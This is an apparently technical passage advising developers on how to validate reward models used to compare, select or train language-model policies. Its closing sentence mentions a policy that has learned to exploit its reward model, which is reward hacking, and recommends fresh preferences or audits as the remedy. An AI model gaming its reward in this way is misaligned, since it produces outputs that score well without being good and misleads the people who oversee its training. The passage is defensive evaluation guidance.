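A developer who uses a reward model to compare policies should test it on human judgements of those policies' outputs. The test should check whether the reward model's errors favour one policy, because overall accuracy can hide this. If they do, the best fix is usually to switch to a reward model unrelated to any of the policies, or to compare rankings from several reward models. R2M, reweighting and refitting on one policy's checkpoint are poor choices here because each adapts the reward model to a single policy.

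For a selector, the developer can label a sample of the target policy's outputs, plot quality against the number of candidates the selector chooses from, and stop before quality starts to fall. Fresh preferences are especially worth collecting for this use because the policy's weights don't change, so the judgements stay relevant as long as the prompts are similar. A small ensemble may help a little. POLAR is rarely practical because it needs reference answers, which users' new questions don't come with.

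A reward model needs more checking when it is used for training than when it is used for scoring or selection. A developer can compute harm-aware accuracy, the spread of scores and the covariance forecast from the same sampled outputs, and so screen many reward models with little extra work and save trial runs for the best few. Those runs should be long enough for the policy to move well away from its starting point. If none of the candidates works, refitting a published recipe is a sensible first step because it needs no new labels. Fresh preferences or random audits are better suited to a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model, since the old labels may be of little use for judging the outputs it now writes.
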